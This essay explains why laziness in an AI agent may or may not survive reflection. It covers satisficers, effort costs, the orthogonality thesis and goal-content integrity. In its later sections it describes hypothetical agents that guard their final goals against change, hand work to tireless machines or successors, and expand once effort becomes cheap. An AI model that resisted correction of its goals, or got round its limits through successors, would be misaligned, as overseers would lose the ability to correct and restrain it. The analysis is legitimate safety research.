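# Would a highly capable agent stay lazy? Laziness as a by-product of costs and as a final goal

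## What is meant by laziness, final goals and reflection

In everyday speech, laziness means being reluctant to work despite being able to. Writers on artificial agents use the word more broadly, for any disposition, whatever its source, to do no more work than the job needs. The effort may be time, computing steps, energy or, in people, a feeling of strain.

Laziness matters to AI safety because many of the failures people fear from powerful AI come from trying too hard. A system that pursues its goal relentlessly has reason to gather resources and to keep its programmers from interfering. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the site accompanying a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, grants that someone who only wants to lie in the sun does neither. This raises the question of why developers should not simply build lazy AIs. Part of the answer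 concerns training methods and commercial pressure. The rest depends on the more general question of whether a very capable agent could stay lazy after looking hard at its own laziness, with the power to get rid of it.

### Four reasons to stop early

*Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that is told to paint one car pink, paints one, and stops. In a variation on this example, the owner has ten cars and would like as many of them pink as possible, but the agent still stops after painting one.

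The agent may stop after one car because painting uses up something it needs for another goal, such as battery power to heat the workshop. Or it may count work as bad in itself. Its goal may also be modest, such as "at least one car is pink", which the first car already satisfies. Finally, it may have stopped only because its routine ended, and have no goal that painting a second car or repairing the first would serve.

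Now suppose that painting no longer takes anything away from the agent's other projects. The agent that was saving its battery paints all ten cars. The agent that dislikes work still stops at one, because an unlimited battery doesn't make it dislike work any less. It would welcome nine more pink cars only if they came about without the work. The agent with the modest goal has no reason to paint a second car and no reason not to, so its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. It also depends on how sure the agent is that the first car is really pink, a complication with large consequences. The agent without a drive stays where it is.

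Some agents stay idle even when work takes no effort, but other changes can tell them apart. If rain washes the paint off the first car, the agent with the modest goal goes back to work, while the one without a drive stays idle. The agent that dislikes work will start painting again if it comes to value each pink car enough, unless its dislike outweighs everything else. A machine's idleness is therefore poor evidence of its motives until somebody varies the circumstances.

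If Anyone Builds It applies much the same test to people who claim to have no large ambitions. In its thought experiment, a friendly genie offers to wipe out malaria and honestly warns them of every side effect. Anyone who would accept has modest plans because large ones take a lot of effort, and is lazy but not easily satisfied. The thought experiment doesn't establish how many people would accept, but it does show that someone who does little may still want a lot.

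### Utility functions, effort terms and stopping rules

A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The reference entry *utility function* gives the example of an agent that assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. The agent ranks gambles by their expected utility, so it prefers vanilla for certain (5) to a 50% chance of chocolate and otherwise nothing (4), but it prefers a 70% chance of chocolate (5.6) to vanilla. Utility measures the agent's preferences and is not something it wants in addition to ice cream. Doubling all the numbers would not change its choices.

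A maximiser follows the slogan of expected utility theory, "choose the act with the highest expected utility" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). Among the three ice-cream options, it takes the 70% gamble. A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. With the threshold at 5, it might take the gamble or the vanilla, whichever it found first. The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s as a more realistic picture of how people and animals choose.

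A satisficer is easy to confuse with a maximiser whose utility function has a ceiling. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes a satisficer that values each paperclip equally and has a target of nine. It meets its target once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. A reader's comment under the essay illustrates the difference with a gamble that has one chance in 10^100 of making 10^101 paperclips. The expected number of paperclips is ten, so the satisficer may accept. A maximiser whose utility stops rising at nine paperclips values the same gamble at only 9 × 10^-100, so it makes nine paperclips instead.

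That maximiser is not lazy, even though its utility has a ceiling. Take the goal "at least one car is pink", with utility 1 if it is true and 0 if not. The agent can never be certain that the goal is met, and, as Arbital points out, it ranks a 0.9999 probability of success above a 0.999 probability. So as long as work costs it nothing, the agent checks the car, repaints it, guards it and checks again, and it may go to any length to raise the probability further, even for a goal this small.

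This changes if the agent's utility function includes even a tiny effort term, which subtracts value for effort spent. Suppose the agent starts with a doubt of 0.001 about the car, each check halves the remaining doubt, and the effort term subtracts 0.00001 in utility per check. The first check gains 0.0005 and the sixth gains about 0.000016. The seventh would gain about 0.000008, which is less than the effort term subtracts, so the agent stops after six checks.

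Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, writes out an effort term for a toy agent that solves a sliding-tile puzzle. A position with the tiles in order is worth 100 − n, where n is the number of moves so far, and any other position is worth −n. A two-move solution therefore scores 98 and a six-move solution scores 94, so the agent avoids needless moves. Its behaviour depends heavily on the relative weights. If the finished puzzle were worth 1 instead of 100, the two-move solution would score −1, and the agent would do better to leave the tiles alone and keep its score of 0.

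A current example, Su's *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), uses a smoother cost. It models a long-lived AI assistant as an employee whose effort the employer cannot see. The agent chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1 and incurs a cost of ½ce², where c sets how costly effort is, so each further bit of effort costs more than the last. In a simplified version where every unit of effort earns the agent a fixed benefit b, it stops at e = b/c, or at full effort if b is larger than c. Su expressly declines to attribute needs or feelings to such agents, and including the cost in the model doesn't require assuming that the assistant gets tired.

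A formula of this kind does not explain why the agent treats effort as a cost. The moves in Menezes's puzzle might stand for energy that the agent could spend on something else, or for something that it wants to keep low regardless. Philosophers have long drawn this distinction. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, describe final value as the value that a thing has "for its own sake" and not for the sake of something else. A final goal, sometimes called a terminal goal, is something that an agent wants in that way. For example, an AI has a final goal if it computes digits of pi simply because it wants more digits. An instrumental disposition is a tendency that an agent has only because it serves its other goals, like the painting agent's habit of saving its battery for the heating.

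Instrumental laziness can extend to thinking. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) observes that an agent may prefer to have less knowledge and intelligence when they require time, effort or storage. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain.

### The orthogonality thesis

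Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the usual starting point for asking whether a highly intelligent agent could have the other kind of laziness, a dislike of effort among its final goals. The thesis holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one orthogonal axis without moving along another.

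The thesis depends on a narrow meaning of intelligence. Bostrom uses the word to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", whatever the ends are. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. Many people would call this man irrational, but he may still be excellent at planning, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. The same is true of an agent that dislikes effort even when effort does not interfere with its other goals. An observer may find this dislike foolish, but that is no evidence that an intelligent agent could not have it.

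The thesis is that such agents are possible, not that they are likely. Bostrom adds in a note that it may be very hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a goal of one's choosing. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* likewise reads it as a claim that at least one such agent exists in the space of possible designs, and allows that a particular design may rule out particular goals. The thesis has no implications for how often present-day training methods would produce an agent with a final dislike of effort.

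The same entry distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the thesis. In the weak form, some agent with the goal exists. In the strong form, that agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to anything about itself, and the only difficulty in pursuing the goal comes from the goal itself. An agent that could go on disliking effort only as long as it never examined the dislike would support the weak form but not the strong one. Both forms have critics. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for example, rejects the separation of intelligence from values on which the thesis rests.

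### Three occasions for revision

An agent reflects when it examines its own goals and dispositions and can change them. Reflection can happen in three kinds of situation, and a lazy disposition might survive it in one but not another.

The mildest kind of reflection is reasoning about one's own costs. The painting agent may discover that a single thin coat peels within a month and that repainting takes longer than applying a second coat at the start. It then works harder today to work less overall. An agent with a final dislike of effort will make this change as readily as one that is saving its battery, and it will dislike effort just as much afterwards.

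Self-modification can change the disposition itself. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, note that any agent that is part of the environment it acts on, and has versatile enough means of acting, can in principle alter itself, for example by rewriting its own source code. But Bostrom argues that agents normally have an instrumental reason not to change their goals, since a future self with different goals would do less to achieve the present ones. He calls this goal-content integrity.

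The remaining occasion is when an agent builds or trains a successor, which may be a later version of itself or a new agent. AI systems already do part of this work, though people remain central to it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Claude now "leads" 26% of research and development at Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that Claude carries a task from a broad instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves.

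Arbital's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice, it will only turn itself into, or build, an agent that thinks the same way in that respect. A satisficer may not meet this definition, because although it approves of building another satisficer, it may also approve of building a maximiser, since either could meet its threshold. Stability does not imply good goals, since an agent that wants only paperclips, and builds only agents that want only paperclips, is also stable. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) examines whether the alignment of language models must be reflectively stable before people can safely hand intellectual work over to them.

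### A preference that survives and a preference that restrains

Suppose the painting agent dislikes doing its own work and still dislikes it after reflection. It then spends an afternoon building a dozen machines that paint day and night. Its preference has survived reflection intact but no longer limits what the agent brings about, which now includes changes to the neighbours' property.

The reverse can also happen. An agent might delete its dislike of effort and still do very little because electricity is expensive where it works. Its restraint would then last as long as the price stayed high.

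An argument that a lazy agent would keep its goals does not show that laziness would make it safe. The orthogonality thesis bears on whether a capable agent can dislike effort, and goal-content integrity bears on whether that dislike would last. For laziness to make an AI safe, the dislike must also keep limiting the total effect of what the agent does, including through machines and successors.

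There are four competing views on what would happen to a lazy agent as it grew more capable. The first is that an agent is lazy only because effort has drawbacks, and that it becomes less lazy as those drawbacks shrink. The second is that avoiding effort can be a final goal, which the agent has no more reason to give up than any other. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from If Anyone Builds It, briefly presents the third view, that a lazy agent would build a harder-working one or turn itself into one as soon as there was an easy way to do so. Menezes defends the fourth, that a sufficiently capable designed agent would end up inert because it would sooner or later rewrite its utility function so that every outcome counted as the best possible.

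## The view that laziness only reflects the price of effort

A shopkeeper may close early on a slow day because she has a better use for the last hour, not because she dislikes the work. The first of the four views holds that all laziness is like this. Effort takes time, energy or attention that the agent could have used for something else it wants, so an agent with any goals has reason to use no more of them than it must.

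The view needs few assumptions. Limited resources are enough to make an agent economise, whatever its goals, so one explanation covers animals, people and machines. It also explains why the same person can be idle at the office and tireless in the garden, which a general dislike of work does not. But the view is so flexible that it could fit almost any behaviour after the fact. To be useful, it needs a way to calculate in advance when an agent ought to stop.

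### Thinking only while it pays

A chess program cannot examine every line of play, so it needs a way to choose which lines to examine and when to move. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard for such choices, "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) contrasts this standard with the perfect rationality of an agent whose thinking uses no time or other resources.

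In a series of papers between 1988 and 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this standard into rational metareasoning, a working method for reasoning about reasoning. The method treats each step of thought as an action with a cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing. The agent keeps taking the most valuable step available until no remaining step has positive value, then acts on whichever option looks best. A person who chooses an effort setting for an AI model makes a rougher version of the same trade-off.

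Further thought can improve a decision only if it might change that decision. Suppose an agent values option A at 10 and option B at 8, and could look more closely at B. If the closer look is equally likely to reveal that B is worth 12 or 4, then half the time the agent would switch to B and gain 2. The look is worth 1 on average, so the agent should take it if it costs less than 1. If B could only turn out to be worth 9 or 7, the agent would choose A either way, so the look would be worth nothing to it even though it would learn something about B.

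Russell and Wefald tested the method on the board game Othello. Their *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) reports that their program soundly beat a standard search while examining far fewer positions, although both programs scored positions in the same way. In Russell's *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (1990), an improved version won six of eight games against a standard search six moves deep, examining about 76,000 positions to its opponent's 4.6 million. Eight games are too few to measure playing strength precisely, but luck is unlikely to explain a sixtyfold difference in the number of positions examined.

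Russell set a penalty on the time the Othello program used, adjusted it until the program played at least as well as its opponent, and let the program choose which computations were worth the time. Someone who saw only how little it searched might have called it lazy, although nobody had made avoiding search one of its goals.

### One agent at two prices

Suppose an agent has a plan worth 80. Another hour of thought would add 3 to its value, and each later hour would add half as much as the one before. Each hour of delay also takes 5 off the value of the agent's other work. Even the first extra hour would therefore mean a net loss of 2, so the agent stops thinking at once and carries out the plan.

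Now the agent can run copies of itself, which think about the plan while it does the other work. An hour of thought costs only the electricity, say 0.05. The sixth hour adds about 0.09, which is more than it costs, but the seventh would add only about 0.047. So the agent has its copies think for six hours, though its goals have not changed.

| Cost of an hour | Hours of thought | Value of the plan minus the cost of thinking |
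|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 80 |
| 1 | 2 | 82.5 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 85.6 |
| 0.005 | 10 | 85.9 |

The 5 here stands for the damage that delay does to other work, so it disappears when that work no longer has to wait. The arithmetic resembles that of the agent checking its pink car, but that agent's effort term could have stayed the same no matter how easy checking became.

This agent can safely consider only the next hour, because each hour adds less than the last. In other cases, looking only one step ahead makes an agent stop too soon. If the first hour added 1 and the second added 10, two hours would gain 11 at a cost of 10, but an agent that considered only the first hour would never begin. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that whenever more thought is worthwhile under the one-step rule, it is also worthwhile under the best policy. The reverse does not hold,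 because changing a decision often takes several computations. Some apparent laziness may therefore come from counting only what the next step of thinking would add.

Hay and colleagues also proved a general limit on how much thinking is worthwhile. On average, the best policy performs no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. The value of perfect information is how much better the agent could expect to do if it learned everything relevant for free. Cutting the cost of a computation to a tenth raises this limit tenfold, but the agent may stop well below it. If perfect information would add 6 to the expected value of the plan in the example, the limit at a cost of 0.05 is 120 hours, twenty times what the agent uses.

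They found a stricter limit for one simple problem. An agent must choose between an option that succeeds half the time and another whose chance of success could equally well be anything from 0 to 1. It can run simulations of the uncertain option before choosing. Success adds 1 to its score, and each simulation lowers its score by a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the agent should run no simulations. If it is 0.01, the agent should run at most 22, and if it is 0.001, at most 247.

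The same trade-off between benefit and effort applies to the capacity for thought, and it doesn't require an agent to like or dislike thinking. A sea squirt has less need of a brain once it has settled on its rock. Bostrom adds that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. An agent may even leave contradictions among its probability estimates if fixing them takes effort and it never meets a bookmaker who could exploit them. But he expects an agent with nearly unlimited aims and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence to put a very high value on improving its own mind.

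### Strain as a signal

Human laziness is an obvious difficulty for this view, because hard thinking can feel unpleasant in itself and people who avoid it seldom have a calculation in mind. Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013), in *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, argue that the feeling results from a calculation the brain has already made. The mental machinery for demanding tasks can serve only a few of them at a time, so using it on one task has an opportunity cost, which is the value of its next-best use. In their theory, the brain compares the value of the current task with this cost, and people feel the result as strain, which moves them to withdraw attention from the task.

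An alternative is nearly always available, since a person can daydream anywhere. According to *Feeling the force*, a study of simulated workdays, the theory says that a hard task feels more effortful than an easy one because it leaves less room for daydreaming, so the person gives up more by doing it. The theory also implies that the same task should be easier to bear when there is less else to do. This fits an experiment in *Too hard, too easy, or just right?* (Embrey, Mason and Newell, 2024), in which students chose harder tasks more often in a bare laboratory than online.

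The main rival explanation was that self-control depends on a store of something, perhaps blood sugar, that hard work depletes. *Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue*, a forum post, quotes the researchers as surprised that none of the scholars who commented on their article defended the blood-sugar version. Whether hard thinking takes extra energy is still disputed. *An Integrated Perspective of Effort and Perception of Effort* (2024) cites animal studies in which mental tasks used up glucose in particular brain regions while blood glucose held steady. Either answer is compatible with the price view, since energy and attention both have other uses. But the answer affects what would lower the price of thinking, because running copies of an agent frees its attention but still takes power.

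The forum post also raises the objection that some people come home from work too exhausted to want to do anything, and it is hard to see what better opportunity their exhaustion could reflect. One reader proposed testing this by asking such a person to stay two hours longer in return for leaving three hours early the next day. If the exhaustion reflects opportunity costs, the better offer should keep them going, but if a store has run out, they will be unable to continue. Another reader, who had often worked to the limit, replied that after fourteen hours further effort nearly ruined what was already done, however strong the motivation. Both explanations may therefore be partly right.

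Holton and Holton (2026), in *When do we experience effort?*, reject cost-based theories of the feeling of effort. They imagine someone who starts a difficult book while wishing to watch television. The book turns out to be gripping and the strain disappears, although television is as attractive as before. In this case, the strain seems to depend on how the book compares with the alternative. They also imagine someone cycling up a steep hill to a party. News that Beyoncé has arrived makes the party a hundred times better, but the hill remains hard work. In this case, the strain seems to depend only on the cost of the climb. Holton and Holton conclude that no single notion of cost fits both cases, and that effort is what people feel when they resist a signal such as pain, fatigue or boredom.

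Their argument gives reason to doubt that strain reliably measures opportunity cost. It is a weaker objection to the idea that people economise, since the cyclist still weighs the climb against the party and keeps pedalling. But it does point to a gap in the price view. Fatigue may exist because it helped our ancestors save energy, yet a tired person may still want rest for its own sake, because the purpose that explains why a feeling evolved need not be a purpose of the person who has it.

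This view may fit machines better. Bostrom writes that it would not be surprising if an intelligent alien had motives concerning food, injury or energy expenditure, because evolution would have shaped it. An artificial mind, however, "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". If nothing in its making gave it such a motive, only the price of effort could make it lazy. But Bostrom claims only that such a mind is possible, and a designer or a training process could still give a machine a dislike of effort.

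### When a cost rule hardens

A more serious objection is that deciding how long to think also takes time. Russell and Subramanian point out that choosing the best computations is often harder than making the decision they are meant to inform. Practical systems therefore rely on shortcuts, such as a fixed limit on how many moves ahead a chess program searches. Russell and Subramanian recommend judging an agent by how its whole program performs across all the situations it will meet, instead of judging each decision separately. The best program for a given machine may well contain rules that apply regardless of how much time or other resources effort currently takes.

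An agent can keep following a rule of this kind after the reason for it is gone. Suppose the agent in the example had adopted the rule "carry out the first good plan" to save effort. If it still follows the rule after the copies arrive, it gives up about 5.6 in value on every plan like the first. Its laziness then reflects the earlier price of effort rather than the current one.

Defenders of the price view can reply that an agent which sees where the rule came from can redo the calculation. Bostrom observes that intelligent agents will routinely change their subgoals as they learn more, even though they have reason to protect their final goals. Reviewing a rule also takes effort, but one review can serve many decisions. If that effort counts as 50, the benefits outweigh it by the ninth plan. An agent with only three plans left would do better to keep the old rule, so its laziness would still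 reflect the effort a review takes.

The reply is convincing as long as the rule is only a habit. Holton and Holton describe someone who sets out for a bar with a colleague and mistakenly turns left, towards home. As soon as the colleague points this out, the person turns right without a struggle. Holton and Holton contrast this with lighting a cigarette, which people also call a habit but which comes from a craving. Seeing that the cigarette is a bad idea does not make the craving easy to resist.

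A rule could also become something the agent wants for its own sake, and then learning the rule's history might not change what the agent wants. Bostrom gives the example of a person who decides to have a child without yet caring much for children, but correctly predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake. If they later recall their original reasons, that does not show that loving the child is a mistake. Likewise, an agent that had come to dislike effort as such could trace the dislike to an old electricity bill and still have it. A defender of the price view then has to argue that capable agents rarely acquire such wants. Whether they do depends on how the agents come about, and calculating costs cannot settle it.

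### What happens as effort gets cheap

If an agent is lazy only because acting takes effort, it should become less lazy as acting takes less effort. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which an agent becomes able to build a probe that copies itself. Without advanced technology, the agent may find gathering resources from space wasteful. Once it has the probe, it can reach much of the universe with one successful launch, so expansion may be worthwhile even if the extra resources are of little use to it. Because expansion keeps getting easier, he argues, it could continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns.

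Greater ability alone does not have this effect. Suppose an upgrade makes the agent with the plan ten times as productive at everything. An hour of thought now adds 30, but delaying the other work by an hour loses 50, so the agent still stops immediately. The copies made a difference because they let it do both jobs. A brilliant agent with one body and many projects might therefore neglect most of them, and seem lazy until it found a way to work on many at the same time.

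Higher stakes can also make the agent work harder when the price of effort stays the same. If the plan mattered a hundred times as much, the first hour would add 300, so the agent would work that hour even at a price of 5. Laziness of this kind would therefore be an unreliable way to keep a powerful AI's plans small, because it would restrain the AI least where the AI had the most to gain.

Testing the prediction requires measuring the price of effort. Effort always has some cost, so a defender of the view could otherwise blame any remaining idleness on that cost. *The economics of cognitive effort* (Westbrook and Braver, 2013) raises a similar problem for the theory of Kurzban and colleagues, and suggests that some of its predictions may be untestable without the formal methods of behavioural economics. Once the price is measured, the view makes definite predictions. At a cost of 0.05 an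 hour, the agent in the example should think for six hours. If it still stops at once, something other than the price is causing it to stop.

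## The view that dislike of effort can be a lasting final goal

Disliking effort as a final goal would be one such cause. The second of the four views is that this dislike can last even in a very capable agent.

The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis, under which a highly intelligent agent can dislike effort for its own sake. The second premise is that an agent judges any change to itself by the goals it has at the time. An agent that dislikes effort will therefore keep the dislike, because losing it would lead the agent to work more, which it now counts as bad.

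### A goal that people would pursue for money

Arbital defends orthogonality by imagining aliens who pay a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make many paperclips, and they would still remember to eat. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same calculations without being paid.

The thought experiment also applies to effort. Suppose the aliens pay for each pink car and deduct a fee for every minute of work. A clever person would look for short cuts, and would stop when the next car brought in less than the fees for painting it. An agent that simply dislikes work can reason in the same way without any payments or fees. Arbital connects the underlying idea with David Hume, who wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. Predicting the results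 of an action is separate from ranking them, so an agent can know exactly how much good another hour of work would do and still prefer to stop.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong argues instead from human goals. He reasons that if people can build an AI of human ability at all, they can build one with any goal that even one person has ever had. If some people dislike effort for its own sake, it would follow that an AI could have that dislike as a final goal, but the theory of Kurzban and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that anyone does.

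Armstrong also has an argument that doesn't depend on such people existing. Someone with a gun to their head will work intelligently at tasks they care nothing about. A designer could combine the threatened worker and the gunman in a single program, in which the gunman's part only has to measure whether the worker's part is obeying. The program would then pursue whatever the gunman demands, which might be to do the job with as little electricity as possible.

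### Why the agent would keep the goal

Arbital illustrates the next step with a pill that would make Gandhi want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he foresees that he would commit murders after taking it. His future self might be happy with the change, but the present Gandhi makes the choice, and he thinks murder is bad. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) turns the same reasoning into a rule that a rational agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off by its current one.

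Su's model of effort can show what this rule implies for a lazy agent. Suppose full effort would earn the agent 2 (b = 2) and that c, which sets how costly effort is, equals 4. Here the cost represents a dislike of effort that the agent holds as a final goal. The agent does best at half effort, where it earns 1, subtracts 0.5 for the effort and is left with 0.5. If it deleted the dislike, it would work at full effort and earn 2. But by its present goals, that much effort counts as a loss of 2, which leaves nothing, so the deletion would make it worse off by 0.5.

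The result does not depend on these numbers. When c is larger than b, the agent loses (c − b)²/2c by deleting its dislike of effort, which is more than zero. When c is no larger than b, the agent is already working at full effort, so deleting the dislike changes nothing. In this model, an agent that can choose its own effort level never gains by caring less about effort.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that an AI needs a standard for comparing goals, and that until it changes its goal, it will use the one it has. The paper answers a common objection, that a really intelligent agent would see that its goals were foolish. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued along these lines that a superintelligent AI would also be better than people at ethics, and so would not go on maximising paperclips.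 Häggström replies that if such an AI considered preserving ecosystems instead, it would ask which goal would lead to more paperclips, and the old goal would usually win. A lazy agent considering whether to become industrious would similarly ask which choice led to less effort for the same results.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the AI could not rise above its narrow outlook and recognise a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its final goal had always been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, rather than to maximise them.

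This answer is consistent, but it makes the conclusion less useful for judging a real machine. An AI that has been idle for years might have a final dislike of effort, or it might have the goal of taking things easy until something worth the trouble comes along. Both would behave the same way until then. The argument shows that a final dislike of effort would tend to last, but not whether any particular idle machine has one.

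Häggström expects a superintelligent agent to change its final goals rarely or never, except in special situations such as when a stronger agent threatens it. He leaves open how often such an agent would examine its final goals, which may depend on its design. Examining them also takes effort, which a lazy agent dislikes.

### Thirty-two paperclips

A dislike of effort can stop an agent when a modest goal would not. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent that wants just 32 paperclips. Like the agent with the pink car, it can always run more tests to become more certain that it has succeeded. It keeps testing, and gathering resources for more tests, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. Bostrom adds the condition that doing so has no relevant cost to the agent, and a dislike of effort would be such a cost.

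An effort term makes the agent stop testing by subtracting a little value for each test. Suppose the agent starts with a 1% doubt about its paperclips, each test removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, and success is worth 1. The first test then gains 0.009, and each later test gains a tenth as much as the one before. If the effort term subtracts a millionth per test, the agent stops after four tests, and if it subtracts a millionth of a millionth, the agent stops after ten. Making the dislike a million times weaker therefore adds only six tests, but without any dislike of effort the agent can keep testing forever.

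This agent may keep testing even when testing takes a lot of effort, because it has no other project that needs its time or energy. However scarce electricity is, the agent has nothing to save it for except more tests. To prefer resting to testing, it needs either a second goal that competes for its resources or a final dislike of effort.

A tiny effort term works here because the gains from testing shrink quickly. It would barely affect an agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible, because if each paperclip is worth 1 and the work of making it subtracts a millionth, the next paperclip is always worth making. To stop that agent, the work on a single paperclip would have to subtract more than 1, or the amount subtracted would have to grow the longer the agent worked, as in Su's model. Even the agent with the modest goal stops only if its effort term also counts tests it hands over to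 other machines.

### Goals about the agent's own thinking

The argument so far treats effort as something in the world that an agent can have goals about, like paperclips. But laziness is partly about how an agent pursues its goals, and defenders of the orthogonality thesis make exceptions for some goals of that kind.

Armstrong writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples is an agent that wants to be much less efficient. Such an agent might start at any level of intelligence but would not stay there long, and it is hard to see how it could have become intelligent. The goal can also be indirect, as when an agent wants to impress people who want it to be less efficient. Bostrom likewise concedes that a mind with "an urgent desire to be stupid" might soon cease to be intelligent. Armstrong therefore defends a narrower thesis, which excludes goals that refer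 intrinsically to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex for the agent to handle. His arguments do not cover the excluded goals, so they leave open whether an intelligent agent could have them.

Arbital makes an exception for goals that require a particular way of thinking as well as a result. Its example is the goal of making paperclips "for some terminal reason other than valuing paperclips". No number of paperclips would satisfy this goal if the agent made them for the wrong reason.

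Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about how much such exceptions matter. In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) raises four challenges to orthogonality and to the companion thesis that agents with very different final goals will share many instrumental ones. One challenge concerns the contradictions that arise when a goal refers to the agent itself. He judges the challenges "far from conclusive" but thinks they justify some caution about predictions based on the two theses.

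A forum post, *Self reference breaks the orthogonality thesis*, extends the exception to every powerful AI that acts on the physical world, whatever it wants. It argues that such an AI is an important part of the world and must therefore include itself in its picture of it. One commenter replied that an accurate picture of the world can be merely an instrumental goal, since an agent needs one to get anything difficult done. Even if the post were right, its argument would apply to an AI that wanted paperclips as much as to a lazy one.

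### Is "use little effort" one of the exceptions?

There is a good case that a strong dislike of effort would undermine an agent's intelligence. Thinking takes effort, so an agent that dislikes effort has a reason to think less, and if the dislike is strong enough, it will think too little to plan well. It may even plan badly how to save effort. In the extreme case, an agent that wanted only to avoid effort could switch itself off, and then it would stay intelligent no longer than Bostrom's mind that wants to be stupid. Armstrong's puzzle about origins also applies, since becoming intelligent usually takes a lot of work.

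The argument for this view starts from the fact that effort can be measured. An electricity meter can record how much energy an agent has used, and a counter can record its computing steps. A goal of keeping these numbers low does not require any particular method of thinking, though it rules out methods that use too many steps, much as a goal of spending little money rules out expensive materials. People already pursue such goals for pay, as when an employer asks a programmer to make a program run in fewer steps.

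The comparison is fair only if the aliens also charge people for time spent planning. A person who could plan for free would do better than an agent whose every thought counts against it. But if planning counts against both, they face the same problem, and wanting to save effort for its own sake doesn't put the agent at a further disadvantage.

Wanting to use little effort is also different from wanting to be inefficient. Armstrong uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. An agent that gets the same result with half the effort is more efficient in this sense, so laziness often gives it a reason to be clever. A lazy agent also doesn't have to make itself intelligent, because its designers can do that work.

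Suppose an agent cares about its job enough to do it no matter what. Keeping its full intelligence takes 3 units of effort a year. One year in twenty, a problem comes up that it can solve at once with its full intelligence but that would otherwise take 100 units of effort. Its intelligence then saves an average of 5 units a year and takes 3, so the agent keeps it purely out of laziness. If the problem came up only one year in fifty, intelligence would save an average of just 2 units a year, and the agent would do better to give it up. A mind with an urgent desire to be stupid would get rid of its intelligence in both cases.

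The answer therefore depends on the kind of effort and on how strongly the agent dislikes it. A dislike of moving or of using electricity looks like an ordinary goal. A mild dislike of computing steps probably does too, although a strong one could reduce the agent's intelligence. A dislike of felt strain is closer to Arbital's exception, because an agent can have it only if its thinking produces something like strain.

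### What the weak and strong forms imply

The weak form of the thesis on Arbital is only that some agent with the goal is possible, which is easy to accept for laziness. A capable planner that gives a small weight to avoiding effort seems possible, though it might stay lazy only because it could not see what it lost by being idle.

On the strong form, a lazy agent needs no blind spot. It can be as good at getting results for little effort as a person whom the aliens pay to do so, and it can know precisely what it is missing. Arbital adds a condition that matters a great deal here. If an agent had special difficulty in making sure that it went on pursuing a goal, or in working out what kind of successor would share it, that would count against the thesis. (Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" differently, to ask whether a goal and a level of intelligence can go together in every environment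 or only in some.)

Dislike of effort may be especially hard to preserve when an agent rewrites itself, because checking a successor is work. Suppose each rewrite has a 1% chance of accidentally removing the dislike, and a careful check cuts that risk to 0.1%. After a hundred rewrites, the dislike has a 37% chance of having survived without checks and a 90% chance with them. An agent that considers only today's effort will skip the check, but a far-sighted one will compare the effort of checking with all the work that a successor without the dislike would do. If that work would take 1,000 units of effort, the agent will be willing to spend up to 9 units on each check. It might also avoid much of the risk by seldom rewriting itself, which should also take less effort.

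Research on formal models of self-modifying agents offers some support for the strong form. Arbital describes designs that can reason about themselves, keep their preferences stable, and let their designers choose the utility function. But in the most recent work it covers, from early 2017, computing time grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the statements the agent reasons about. In a simple case, adding one unit to the size squares the computing time, so a billion steps become a billion billion. An agent that disliked computing would have a strong reason to avoid this kind of reasoning. The models therefore show that reflection need not undermine a goal in general, but they are weaker evidence when the goal is to think little.

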